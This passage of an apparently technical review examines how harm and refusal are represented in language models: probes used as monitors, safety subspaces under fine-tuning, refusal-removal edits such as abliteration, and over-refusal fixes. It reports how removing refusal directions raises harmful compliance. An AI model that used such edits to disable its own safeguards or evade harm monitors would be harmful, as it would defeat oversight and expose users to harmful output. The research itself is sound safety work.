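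This is compatible with a Π near 0. Explicit wording raises both the harm reading and the chance of refusal, so the two rise and fall together even if neither affects the other. Mishra and colleagues remove this common cause by comparing models on the same prompts, but a monitor in actual use has no such control.

Karne also found some causal evidence that a separate safety classifier treated explicitness itself as a sign of harm. Adding a direction for explicitness to the classifier's activations made it flag nearly all the indirect requests, most of which it had previously missed. This happened even when the direction came only from harmless requests.

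Explicitness may also affect readings over a long conversation. In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, Husieva and Alvarez (2026) fitted harm directions in three models, using conversations about harmful and harmless goals on the same topics. The two kinds of conversation became easier to separate as they went on, and the full history separated them better than the latest message alone. The harm directions had low cosine similarity with a direction separating conversations where the model complied from those where it did not.

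That direction is only a proxy for refusal, and low cosines are weak evidence of separation. The growing separability could also reflect wording, since Husieva and Alvarez note that later turns may state the harmful aim more openly. The study is correlational, so it can't show whether the model used the harm signal.

### What separation without robustness is worth

Independence from the model's plan is easy to achieve: a TF-IDF classifier uses only the prompt's text, so its Π is exactly 0. An independent harm reading is useful as a monitor only if it also detects harm that both refusal and a text classifier miss. On mixed prompts, the instruction-token readings mostly fail that test, and Llama Guard 3, which is just as independent, detected more harm.

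The separation is more useful for diagnosis. If a model starts refusing less after further training, a stable reading at the instruction token suggests that the problem lies between recognition and refusal. The probe only has to behave consistently on the same prompts across versions of one model. It doesn't have to work on new kinds of prompt, where it often fails. At their original thresholds, Cao and colleagues' instruction-token probes flagged only 27% to 51% of harmful requests from new sources. The template-token probes flagged 97% to 99%, but also flagged 47% to 83% of harmless requests that looked harmful.

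Llorente-Saguer's harm reading still detected harm after refusal was removed, but Schwarz's adaptation of it did much worse on matched pairs than on ordinary prompts. A probe refitted after erasure may therefore score well only because the model still represents topics and phrasing. Conversely, projecting out a direction fitted to ordinary prompts may remove those features but leave the distinction between harmful and harmless requests on the same topic.

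A better test would be to refit the probe on matched pairs before and after the edit, alongside a text-only classifier. Schwarz came close to this, since two of the five models had modified refusal behaviour. Their AUROCs on the pairs were 0.701 and 0.812, so some of the distinction was still readable in those models. But the study did not include their unmodified versions, so it can't show whether the edit had weakened the distinction.

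## Whether safety shares its subspace with ordinary capability

Developers usually adapt a chat model to a new task, such as mathematics tutoring, by fine-tuning it, which changes its weights. Weights are the numbers learned in training, and they stay fixed while the model runs, whereas activations change with each prompt. Fine-tuning can weaken refusal even when the new data are harmless, as it did in the experiments by Cao and colleagues. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) lists several defences that try to prevent this by keeping the new learning out of a "safety subspace", including SafeGrad, SaLoRA and GuardSpace. Such a defence avoids side effects only if ordinary learning doesn't need the same subspace.

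Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, found no linear subspace that belonged to safety alone in the five models they tested: Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 2 7B, and Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. They use "safety" to mean how harmless a model's replies are, so it combines harm recognition with refusal.

### Filtering what a model learns

The candidate subspaces came from the alignment update, which is the difference between the weights of a chat model and those of its base model:

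Δ_A = W_A − W₀

For each weight matrix, the top k directions in a singular value decomposition of the update form the columns of a matrix U_k, and P_k = U_k U_kᵀ projects onto their span. Because developers teach many things besides safety at this stage, Ponkshe and colleagues built a second set of subspaces by training base models only on safe answers.

They then fine-tuned the chat models on 20,000 mathematics problems or on 4,000 harmful questions and answers. Each run gave a new update Δ, which they filtered in one of two ways before adding it to the chat model:

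keep only the candidate subspace: W_A + P_k Δ

remove the candidate subspace: W_A + (I − P_k) Δ

The energy-kept ratio is the share of the update that lies in the subspace:

energy kept = ‖P_k Δ‖_F² / ‖Δ‖_F²

‖·‖_F² is the sum of the squared entries. An update that moves 3 units inside the subspace and 4 units at right angles to it has a ratio of 9/25, or 0.36. A random subspace covering a quarter of the dimensions keeps about a quarter of the energy. One random control picked k of the alignment update's singular vectors at random, and the other took them from a random matrix.

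The ratio grew in proportion to k and was about the same for the top alignment directions as for random ones. This was true of both mathematical and harmful updates, so neither was concentrated in the supposed safety subspace.

The filtered models did behave differently depending on which directions the filter kept. The table shows the results of keeping a quarter of the directions from the alignment update, either the top ones or a random selection. Maths is accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, and harm is another model's rating of the replies to harmful requests, from 1 (least harmful) to 5.

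| Model | Test | Before | Random quarter | Top quarter | Whole update |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Maths | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| | Harm | 1.55 | 1.66 | 1.80 | 2.09 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Maths | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| | Harm | 1.47 | 1.55 | 1.71 | 2.16 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Maths | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| | Harm | 1.30 | 1.44 | 1.56 | 2.12 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Maths | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
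| | Harm | 2.80 | 3.11 | 3.29 | 4.07 |
| Llama 2 7B | Maths | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| | Harm | 1.74 | 1.91 | 2.34 | 3.41 |

The top directions generally amplified whatever the model was learning. In Llama 3.2 1B, they produced 35% of the full gain in maths and 39% of the full increase in harm, while random directions produced 13% and 24%. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any change in the top directions has a large effect.

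The amplification was slightly uneven. In Llama 2 7B, the top quarter produced 40% of the maths gain, compared with 30% for random directions, and 36% of the harm, compared with 10% for random directions. In four of the five models, the advantage over random directions was larger for harm than for maths. Most of the maths differences are only one or two hundredths, which is too small to show whether the amplification really favours harm.

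For the removal test, Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful examples. They report that harm and maths accuracy fell together as they removed the alignment directions. Harm should have fallen faster if those directions carried the harmful part of the fine-tuning. Removing the top directions lowered accuracy more than removing random ones did, and didn't reduce harm any faster.

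The exact scores are hard to interpret because the tables label them as results of keeping the directions, and they rise with the fraction of directions used. This matters less at a fraction of one half, where roughly half the update remains whether the directions are kept or removed. For Llama 2 7B, the full mixed update raised the maths score from 0.20 to 0.30 and the harm score from 1.74 to 3.08. The half-sized update gave 0.25 for maths and 2.15 for harm with the alignment directions, and 0.26 and 2.09 with random ones. Halving the update therefore preserved a larger share of the maths gain than of the increase in harm, but the alignment directions did no better than random ones.

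Filtering one layer at a time in Qwen2.5 1.5B didn't separate the two either. The pattern also held in a Llama 3.2 1B model made safer with direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers.

### Overlap between updates and between prompts

Some other subspace might still be specific to safety. To look for one, Ponkshe and colleagues compared the main directions of different updates. For each of two matrices V and W, they took the fewest singular vectors that held a chosen share of its energy. These k_V and k_W vectors form the columns of Q_V and Q_W, and the mode subspace overlap is

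overlap = ‖Q_Vᵀ Q_W‖_F² / min(k_V, k_W)

The overlap is 0 if every direction in one subspace is orthogonal to every direction in the other, and 1 if one subspace contains the other. For random subspaces of a d-dimensional space, its expected value is max(k_V, k_W)/d, because Q_Vᵀ Q_W has k_V × k_W entries, each with an average square of 1/d. This baseline matters when interpreting an overlap. For example, two planes in three-dimensional space that meet at a right angle share a line, so their overlap is 0.5, which is below the average of 0.67 for random planes.

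Alignment makes a model safer and harmful fine-tuning makes it less safe, so both updates should use a safety subspace if there is one. The overlap measure ignores sign, so it counts opposite movements along the same axis as overlap. All pairs of updates overlapped more than chance predicts, but the alignment and harmful updates were not the closest pair in any layer. The mathematical and harmful updates overlapped most, except in the models that the researchers had safety-tuned themselves, where the mathematical and safety updates did.

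This is evidence of a common learning subspace, although some of the overlap may come from the shared training procedure. The mathematical and harmful updates started from the same chat model and used the same training settings, whereas the developer's alignment update came from a separate, much larger training run. Comparing two harmful updates from separate datasets would show how much overlap to expect when the purpose is the same.

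Ponkshe and colleagues applied the same measure to activations, using 5,000 prompts from each of three datasets: competition mathematics and two harmful sets, BeaverTails and ToxiGen. They recorded activations at the last generated token and averaged the overlap over layers 65% to 90% of the way through the network. Every pair of datasets overlapped more than chance predicts, and the two harmful sets sometimes overlapped more with mathematics than with each other. They plotted these overlaps but did not give exact values.

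### What the overlap can miss

A linear probe could surely tell competition mathematics from hate speech, however much their main subspaces overlap. Suppose each activation has three coordinates. The first two vary between −10 and 10 with the wording of the prompt, and the third is 1 for harmful prompts and −1 for mathematical ones:

harmful: (±10, ±10, 1)

mathematical: (±10, ±10, −1)

The first two coordinates hold 200/201 of the energy in both sets. At a threshold of 99%, both subspaces are the plane of those two coordinates, so the overlap is exactly 1, even though the third coordinate separates the sets perfectly. At a threshold of 100%, both subspaces fill the whole space, so the overlap is still 1.

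A measure that ranks directions by energy would probably also miss a refusal direction like the one in OLMo-3, which had very low variance. This is an inference, since Ponkshe and colleagues did not measure the variance along a refusal direction in their models. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) offers some indirect support. To build a safety subspace for models that screen text, it multiplies the difference between the harmful and benign means by five so that this difference dominates the top singular vectors. The scaling would be unnecessary if the difference already dominated them.

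The experiments on weights differ from projecting a direction out of activations in another respect. If a layer multiplies its input x by its weights, the two edits give

filtering the update: W_A x + (I − P) Δx

projecting the output: (I − P)(W_A + Δ)x

Filtering the update changes only what fine-tuning added to the original chat model. In the two models checked, scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, stayed at about 61–62% and 64–65% under every filter. The "utility" that fell was mathematics learned during fine-tuning, so the results can't show whether the arithmetic a model already knows depends on its safety directions.

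Read literally, the formulas also cover only the output side of each weight matrix. A simple update has the form r·hᵀ, which adds the direction r to the output in proportion to how far the input extends along h. Suppose that safety training adds r·hᵀ, where h is a harm direction, and mathematics training adds r·mᵀ, where m is at right angles to h. Both updates write to the same output direction, so their overlap is 1 and no output-side projection can separate them. An input-side projection separates them completely. If h has length 1,

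r·hᵀ(I − hhᵀ) = 0 and r·mᵀ(I − hhᵀ) = r·mᵀ

It is unknown whether real updates separate this cleanly, but SaLoRA and GuardSpace derive their constraints from activations, so the negative result may not apply to them.

A simpler problem with the subspaces meant to isolate safety is that they come from training that did little to make the model safer. Training Llama 2 7B only on safe answers lowered its harm rating from 4.27 to 3.54, whereas Meta's chat version scored 1.74.

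Ponkshe and colleagues dispute the claim that one stable subspace encodes safety and nothing else, and survives further training. They don't dispute the weaker claim that a direction can control refusal in a particular model. Their evidence is good for the subspaces they tested, but it leaves open whether a narrow harm or refusal direction is separate from mathematics in the activations.

### Methods that treat safety as separate

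Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2025) argue in *LSSF* that safety occupies a low-rank subspace isolated from general ability. They trained a chat model on 500 harmful examples and subtracted the resulting weights from the original ones to get a "safety vector". They kept only the part of this vector that lay along the main directions of the layers' outputs on harmful requests and refusals. Adding that part to a fine-tuned model restored its refusals.

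Adding only the projected part of the safety vector to a Llama 3.1 8B model fine-tuned to classify news raised its refusal rate on one set of harmful requests from 4% to 100%, while classification accuracy went from 86% to 85%. Adding the whole vector, as an earlier method did, lowered accuracy to 69% and raised refusals only to 51%. The projection also helped preserve more general abilities. Training Llama on jailbreak examples made it safer but cut its score on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, from 68.3 to 20.0. Adding only the projected part of that change to the original model gave the same safety scores as the training did, with a BBH score of 68.5.

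These results show that developers can strengthen refusal with little damage to other abilities, but they don't show that the subspace contains only safety. Zhou and colleagues added a component and never projected the subspace out to see what else the model lost. Their main experiments also lack a control that uses a random subspace of the same rank. An update like r·hᵀ would be just as selective even if mathematics used the same output direction, because the update does nothing when the input contains no harm.

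*Safety at One Shot* (2026) reports that the weight changes that restore safety are low-rank, lying in so few dimensions that a single refusal example nearly spans them. This does not show that safety is separate from ordinary capability, because the model could also use those dimensions for mathematics.

*AsFT* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that harmful updates are almost orthogonal to the alignment direction in Llama 2 7B, with an average cosine of 0.0006, against 0.0085 for random directions. The random figure is suspiciously high. Even within one 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.0002, so 0.0006 isn't unusually low. The practical result is stronger. Penalizing movement away from the alignment direction lowered the share of harmful replies from 21.5% to 4.1%, averaged over training sets with different amounts of harmful data,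 while accuracy on news classification stayed at about 83%. However, a simple classification task may need only a small change to the weights, so penalizing most changes may barely reduce accuracy.

Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, apply the constraint to activations. They freeze the model and train small edits that turn an activation h into h̃, with a penalty on the part of the edit that lies in a refusal subspace:

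loss = task loss + λ‖P_ref(h̃ − h)‖²

As a stress test, they trained models on only ten harmful examples. The results for Llama 3.1 8B include LoRA, a standard method that trains small matrices added to the weights, and two other defences that work on representations:

| Method | Harmful requests fulfilled | GSM8K accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LoRA | 70.5% | 76.0% |
| Circuit Breaker | 23.0% | 73.0% |
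| RepBend | 12.0% | 70.5% |
| RefusalGuard | 0.9% | 67.0% |

RefusalGuard preserved refusal almost completely, but GSM8K accuracy was 9 points lower than with LoRA, and 10 points lower in Gemma 2 9B. Asif and Amiri consider this a favourable trade-off. The lower accuracy is some evidence against separation, because protecting a subspace that mathematics doesn't use should not reduce mathematical accuracy. But it may have another cause, since the four methods differ in many ways and the main utility comparison omits the most useful control, the same kind of edit without the penalty.

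Poppi and Lukas (2026), in *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion*, give better evidence that blocking one direction can be selective. They propose that early training creates a model's dominant behaviour and that alignment shifts the model only slightly from it, so later fine-tuning tends to pull the model back. They defined a "reversion direction" from the model's training history. The cosine similarity between this direction and the drift in the model's activations was 0.43 after the first update and 0.65 by step 20. Blocking movement along the direction reduced harmfulness from 19.0% to 8.5% with little loss in task performance.

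Much of the model's new learning therefore didn't depend on that direction. But nearly half of the harmfulness remained, and Poppi and Lukas don't claim to have found a unique safety direction. After the block, the final cosine was −0.21, not 0, so the model had moved the opposite way along the axis, and some of the improvement may come from this.

A selective edit need not rely on a fixed subspace. Bach et al. (2026), in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning*, look for weight changes that make harmful replies less likely while preserving task performance. They report fewer harmful replies with equal or better utility across several model families.

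### Orthogonality that breaks down during training

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that fine-tuning can start at right angles to a model's safety directions and still curve into them. They therefore see false reassurance in the argument that a random change to the weights should barely affect safety if safety depends on few directions. With 100 safety directions among a billion weights, only about one part in ten million of a random update's squared length would lie along them.

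Two weights are enough to show how. Suppose that x affects the new task, y affects safety, and fine-tuning minimizes

loss = −x − c·x·y

Training starts at x = y = 0, where the slope along y is zero, so the first step changes only x. But as soon as x grows, the slope along y becomes −c·x and training starts to change y as well. After a short time t,

x ≈ t and y ≈ c·t²/2

If moving along y reduces safety by λy²/2, the reduction after training time t is about λc²t⁴/8. Doubling the training time multiplies the reduction by 16, which would make a gradual process look like a sudden collapse.

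Springer and colleagues prove a general version for cases where safety depends on a few directions of high curvature, the first update is nearly orthogonal to them, and the curvature of the fine-tuning loss bends the path towards them. The damage then grows at least as fast as the fourth power of time in early training. In the example, a defence that removes the safety directions only from the first update would fail, because that update has no component along y. Removing y from every update would work. In a real network the sensitive directions also rotate, so the defence would have to re-estimate them as training proceeds.

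The proof shows that orthogonality can break down in this way, but doesn't show that it usually does. The researchers confirmed that safety-related curvature is concentrated in few directions. They didn't measure how strongly training bends towards those directions, because that required too much computation, and they didn't test the fourth-power law. They also tested a score for how far a weight change lies along the high-curvature directions. The score distinguished most of the datasets that damaged safety from the benign ones after full fine-tuning, but showed no clear relationship with harm after LoRA fine-tuning.

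The outcomes also varied too much to call the damage inevitable. After full fine-tuning on 100 mathematics problems, Qwen3 1.7B's harm rating rose from 1.24 to 3.42, while Llama 3.2 3B's rose only from 1.11 to 1.38. With LoRA, Llama's rating was 1.10, no worse than before. In Poppi and Lukas's experiments, the drift was already far from orthogonal to the reversion direction after a single update, so it did not need to bend gradually toward that direction. But their direction is in activation space and may have little to do with the high-curvature directions in the weights.

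Even a safety edit that stays intact in the weights may not preserve the behaviour. *Does Downstream Fine-Tuning Undo Embedded Activation Steering?* examined five models whose weights contained an edit that changed refusal or the length of replies. Further training sometimes reversed much of the behavioural change while undoing less than 2% of the edit. A likely explanation, from *Safety Anchor* (2026), is that large models have many ways to produce the same behaviour, so training can get around a constraint on the weights.

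Fine-tuning may also damage the step between recognizing harm and refusing. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that harmless fine-tuning leaves the internal representation of safety in place and mainly disrupts late MLP layers, which determine whether that representation leads to a refusal. This fits Cao and colleagues' finding that harm stayed readable at the instruction token while refusal weakened. Such disruption would also explain why mathematics training can damage safety without using the directions that represent harm.

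## What projection edits do to harmless requests and unrelated tasks

One use of projection edits is to make a chat model answer harmless requests it wrongly declines while still refusing harmful ones. In *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, Wang and colleagues tried this with a false-refusal vector w, computed from harmless prompts that sound harmful. This vector overlapped with the true-refusal vector v, computed from harmful prompts. Projecting w out of Llama-2-7B's activations raised compliance with a set of hard harmless prompts from 14.8% to 100%, but it also raised compliance with harmful prompts from 2.3% to 46.1%.

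They therefore subtracted the overlap before making the edit. If v has length 1, the new vector is

w' = w − λ·v(v·w)

With λ = 1, w' is at right angles to v, so projecting it out leaves each activation's component along v unchanged at that point in the network. The model then answered 65.6% of the hard harmless prompts and 3.1% of the harmful ones. In another table in the paper, compliance with harmful prompts is 1.6% before the edit and 5.4% after it. The two figures for compliance after the edit differ probably because a trained classifier scored the replies in that table and a list of refusal phrases scored the others. With 128 harmful prompts, the increase is one prompt by the first count and about five by the second. Scores on general benchmarks changed by less than one point.

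Compliance rose by 51 percentage points on new prompts from the dataset used to compute the vector, but by only 29 on hard prompts from XSTest and 6 on OKTest. A single vector may not correct all over-refusals. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* reports that the direction for refusing harmful prompts was much the same across tasks, whereas the activations of wrongly refused harmless prompts lay among those of answered prompts from the same task.

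### What partial subtraction trades

Some harmless requests have something in common with harmful ones. Llama-2-7B still refused to explain how to cut the heads off fish for cooking when the overlap was fully subtracted. When slightly less of it was subtracted, the model agreed to help but warned that this could harm the fish's health. It answered without a warning when even less was subtracted.

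A small example shows why. Suppose a model refuses when two coordinates add up to more than 0.5. The first is high for harmful prompts, and the second is high for harmless prompts that contain alarming words. Let v = (1, 0) and w = (0.6, 0.8). The three prompts are a harmful request at (1, 0), the fish question at (0.6, 0.8) and a question about killing the lights at (0.3, 0.8). The table gives the sum of the coordinates after each edit.

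| Overlap subtracted | Harmful request | Fish heads | Killing the lights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No edit | 1.00 | 1.40 | 1.10 |
| All | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Half | 0.55 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| None | 0.16 | 0.00 | −0.05 |

Subtracting all the overlap fully protects the harmful refusal but leaves the fish question above the threshold. Subtracting half gets the fish question answered but brings the harmful request close to being answered too. Partial subtraction therefore lets the model answer more ambiguous requests but reduces the safety margin. When Wang and colleagues subtracted less, compliance with harmful prompts stayed low in Llama-2-13B but rose faster in three other models.

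Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) retested the fully subtracted version in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*. The edit raised Llama-2-7B's compliance with hard harmless prompts from 26.5% to 67.9% and lowered its share of safe replies to one collection of harmful prompts from 99.8% to 97.7%. The more recent Qwen3-8B answered 84.4% of the hard harmless prompts before the edit, which added only 1.4 points.

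### Projecting gradients during training

Chen and colleagues propose projecting something else. When a model trains on an example, the gradient gives the direction in weight space along which a small step changes the loss fastest. They collected gradients for harmful prompts paired with refusals and took the main directions as a refusal subspace. They then fine-tuned models on harmful prompts, ordinary prompts and harmless prompts that sound harmful, and removed the subspace from the gradients of the last group only:

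g' = g − Pg

P projects onto the refusal subspace. Like HARC, which ties harm recognition to refusal, this method changes what the model learns without removing anything from its activations.

Chen and colleagues show when blocking part of the update can reduce over-refusal, even though the blocked part comes from examples that teach the model to answer. A helpful reply and a refusal to the same prompt share a lot, such as fluent English about the same subject, so an update that makes one more likely can also make the other more likely. Removing the blocked part favours the helpful reply if that part would have raised the log-probability of the refusal more than that of the helpful reply. This condition held for about 70% to 76% of the prompts tested, but how strongly it held was only modestly correlated with the benefit to each prompt (0.24 to 0.33).

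To find out whether the choice of subspace matters, they also removed random subspaces and subspaces from ordinary prompts, all with the same number of dimensions. These are the average compliance rates for Llama-2-7B on five sets of harmless prompts that sound harmful:

| Subspace removed from the gradients | Compliance |
| --- | --- |
| None | 85.5% |
| Harmful prompts | 87.4% |
| Random | 81.1% |
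| Ordinary prompts | 73.1% |

Removing the subspace from ordinary prompts did the most damage, which suggests that a model learns to answer alarming but harmless questions much as it learns to answer any other. This is consistent with the overlap in weight space between safety training and ordinary learning.

In the random control, removing a few random directions lowered compliance by 4.4 points, more than twice the 1.9-point gain from the harmful subspace. This is puzzling because a few random directions among what must be millions of trainable weights contain almost none of a gradient, so removing them should have had almost no effect. Chance variation in training is unlikely to explain the drop, since ordinary fine-tuning typically varied by less than one point across random seeds. Something else may have differed between the runs, so the gain is weak evidence that the harmful subspace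 is special.

The repetitive wording of refusals also explains part of the subspace. Ten directions held 78% of the gradient energy when the researchers paired harmful prompts with refusals, 57% when they paired ordinary prompts with the same refusals, and 29% when they paired ordinary prompts with helpful replies. The harmful content of the prompts therefore contributes too.

The full method also trains the model to separate, in its final layer, harmful prompts from harmless ones that sound alarming. In the original Llama-2-7B, a linear probe separated the two kinds with an AUROC of 0.858 about 40% of the way through the network but only 0.678 near the end. The late activations may be similar because the model is about to refuse both kinds, so the lower score doesn't mean the earlier layers failed to distinguish them.

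Three human raters assessed replies to 200 harmless prompts. The model refused 21.5% of the prompts after ordinary fine-tuning and 10.0% with the full method. The share of replies that were helpful and correct rose from 66.5% to 76.0%. With the full method, about one reply in seven was neither a refusal nor useful, and a compliance rate would count those replies as successes.

### What standard benchmarks miss

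A short-answer test such as MMLU is unlikely to catch the damage an edit does to long replies, because it typically needs only the letter of an answer. If an edit changes one token in a thousand, a one-letter answer changes 0.1% of the time, but a 1,000-token reply has a 63% chance of at least one change (1 − 0.999^1000), and every later token depends on the changed text. Most such changes are harmless.

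Stable scores can also come from how researchers choose an edit. Wang and colleagues discarded candidate vectors that strongly changed the model's predictions for its first token, and they attribute the steady MMLU scores to this. Their result shows that at least one refusal vector in these models has few side effects, but not that refusal vectors generally do.

The effect on truthfulness is harder to interpret. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) tested a model after removing its refusal direction. Scores for general knowledge, common sense and instruction following changed by at most one point, but the score on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, fell by 7.1 points. The model no longer refused any harmless requests on XSTest, but its compliance with harmful requests rose from 14.5% to 55.5%.

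The score on TruthfulQA might have dropped because the model declined to answer less often, not because it knew less. When Wang and colleagues made the opposite edit, adding the true-refusal vector, the score rose from 45.3 to 64.6 while performance on general benchmarks got worse. The model had become more likely to decline, and declining earns points on the test. This explanation wouldn't apply to the multiple-choice version of the test.

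The edit sometimes improved accuracy on the court study's task, summarizing criminal cases. The original model left out crucial details of some offences that the edited model kept. Over-caution can therefore damage a reply without producing a refusal, and a refusal rate would not measure that damage either.

*Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* examined 21,600 decisions from two model families for changes in how the models decide. After refusal was removed, models in both families became more optimistic, used fewer words that express uncertainty, and justified themselves at greater length. Weaker instruction following did not explain these changes. Expressed confidence rose in one family and fell in the other. The study also found that an earlier result, that the edit removes doubt, came from comparing two models that had been compressed differently.

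These changes in tone and disposition do not show that the model is worse calibrated. A well-calibrated model is right, for example, about 70% of the time when it claims 70% confidence. Measuring that requires questions with known answers. A model that uses fewer hedging words after the edit could be overconfident, or it could have been too hesitant before.

Losses are clearer on reasoning tests. Yamaguchi and colleagues found declines in reasoning models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and a set of difficult mixed tasks. They suggest that refusal and general capability are partly entangled. But they computed the direction from activations during the chain of thought, so it may have included features of reasoning text unrelated to refusal. Small disturbances also have more time to accumulate over a long chain of thought.

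The available evidence on long replies comes from edits for behaviours other than refusal. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that strong steering towards compassion lengthened replies from about 360 to 1,000 tokens with one method, while two other methods kept the length at or below normal. Steering towards honesty had no such effect. The effect on length therefore depends on the behaviour and the method, so a test of refusal edits would need to measure length separately.

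### Reports about injected concepts

One side effect looks like a gain in ability. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) studied whether a model can report a disturbance in its own activations. The researchers added a vector for a concept such as "bread" to the residual stream, explained the experiment to the model and asked whether it detected an injected thought. They also asked the same question without injecting anything, to measure false alarms.

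| Gemma 3 27B | Unedited | Refusal direction suppressed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reports an injected concept | 10.8% | 63.8% |
| Reports one and names it correctly | 4.6% | 24.1% |
| False alarms | 0% | 7.3% |

The gap between real detections and false alarms grew from about 11 to 57 points, so the edited model was not just saying yes more often. Four other models gave similar results. One proposed explanation is that training teaches chat models to deny having thoughts or internal states, and that this denial depends partly on refusal. Detection also rose in models fine-tuned to affirm such states.

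The unedited model already had at least part of this ability, since it reported the concept about 39% of the time when the injection was twice as strong. The researchers focused their comparison on the weaker injection because the edited model began to lose coherence at higher strengths. They also found features that promote the answer "No" by default and weaken when something disturbs the activations. These features survived the suppression of refusal, so the edit did not work by deleting them.

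These results show that a direction computed from harmful and harmless requests can affect answers to a question unrelated to harm, though they don't imply that the model is conscious. Testing only mathematics and general knowledge would not have revealed this effect.

### Replies to people who disclose suicidal thoughts

A person who tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts is usually seeking support, not instructions, so a refusal can be a safety failure. In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) tested whether fewer refusals lead to better replies. They had a language model score replies to posts from three social-media datasets, using a 29-item checklist of risks that included inattention, stigma, false information and uncritical agreement.

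The researchers computed a refusal direction from general harmful and harmless requests, leaving out anything about suicide or self-harm. It still predicted which disclosures the two most refusal-prone models would refuse, with AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.93. They then suppressed this direction and, separately, gave the unedited models a response protocol developed with clinicians. The table shows the results for posts from a Reddit support forum, chosen to include every post that the model had originally refused:

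| Model | Condition | Refused | Named the risk | Reply flagged as risky |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-4-mini | Unedited | 35.3% | 49.8% | 44.7% |
| | Refusal suppressed | 18.6% | 38.4% | 71.4% |
| | Clinicians' protocol | 1.7% | 100% | 2.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Unedited | 34.0% | 73.7% | 48.2% |
| | Refusal suppressed | 0.3% | 52.6% | 71.9% |
| | Clinicians' protocol | 0.5% | 100% | 2.8% |

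"Refused" includes replies that only referred the person elsewhere or gave a generic response. Across the two models and three datasets, suppressing refusal increased the share of risky replies in five of six comparisons and left it unchanged in the other. Suppressing a random direction had little effect on the Reddit posts. Part of the increase may be because longer, more engaged replies contain more that the checklist can flag. This explanation doesn't make the replies safer, and the protocol shows that a model can engage without this risk.

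The edited models also mentioned suicide or self-harm less often in all six comparisons. They may have recognized the risk less well, but refusals often include the reason for refusing, so removing the refusal may have just removed the mention. Refitting a probe for suicide risk after the edit would help distinguish these explanations.

The protocol had lowered Phi-4-mini's activations along the refusal direction. In a further test, the researchers restored these activations while keeping the protocol in place. Refusals of the Reddit posts rose from 1.7% to 10.5%, but only 3.7% of replies were risky. The protocol therefore improved the replies mostly through some mechanism other than its effect on the refusal direction.

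In a wider test of eight models on the Reddit posts, telling the models that a post expressed suicidal thoughts significantly increased the share of risky replies in four and reduced it in none. Recognizing the danger, deciding to engage and knowing how to reply seem to be separate.

### Three causes of side effects

An edit can have side effects because the model uses the same features for several purposes, the prompts used to compute the direction mixed several concepts, or the edit acts where it isn't needed. Distinguishing these causes is useful because their remedies differ.

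*Which Words a Model Fears* (Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, 2026) provides good evidence for shared features. The researchers appended harm-related words and neutral words of similar length to the same prompts and compared the activations just before the reply. Each comparison used the same request, so the result could not come from differences between harmful and harmless datasets. For 21 of 24 word pairs, the average change pointed in nearly the same direction as the overall average, with cosines of 0.82 to 0.96. Moving activations along this direction raised or lowered refusal in all eight models tested.

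The direction therefore responds to alarming words regardless of what the request means, and shifting it affects both harmful and harmless prompts. This resembles the shared trade-off that Joad and colleagues found when they steered along eleven kinds of refusal direction. If the model uses one signal for both kinds of request, computing the direction from better prompts will not separate them. Separating them would require something else, such as another direction or further training.

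The study of suicidal disclosures also points to shared features, since the prompts behind its refusal direction contained nothing about suicide.

Correlated prompts are a flaw in the experimenter's data. If the two sets of prompts differ in more than the intended property, a difference of means picks up the other differences too. The false-refusal vector reduces this problem, but its gains vary across datasets, which suggests that it still contained something specific to the prompts used to compute it. Side effects caused by this flaw should shrink when researchers recompute the direction from better-matched prompts or use an erasure method that preserves a second variable.

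The distinction is less clear in a trained model. If alarming words and harm usually occurred together in the developer's safety training data, the model may have learned one feature for both before anyone edits it.

The third cause is applying an edit too widely. *Residual Paving* (Hinkley and Najafirad, 2026) splits a selective edit into the change itself and a switch that determines from the prompt whether to apply it. The edit was meant to turn refusals on a designated set of prompts into safe, reframed answers and leave all other responses unchanged. But on harmful prompts outside that set, Gemma 3 4B's refusal rate fell from 81.6% to 65.3%. The switch was often on for these prompts when it should have been off, with an average strength of 0.76.

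Hinkley and Najafirad then replaced the switch's decisions with the correct labels. The refusal rate on the other harmful prompts returned to 81.6%, and a combined score for preserving behaviour improved in all six models tested, by a median of 12.9 points. The recovery in refusals was guaranteed, because a correct switch never applies the edit to those prompts, so it doesn't show that the edit would be harmless if misapplied. But the edit still worked on the designated prompts, so the main weakness was deciding when to use it.

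The designated prompts and the other harmful ones may have similar activations, which would make that decision hard for the same reason that refusal features are hard to separate. The switch's training data also included only 192 harmful prompts to leave alone, compared with 1,000 ordinary ones. The test set contained only 98 such harmful prompts, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

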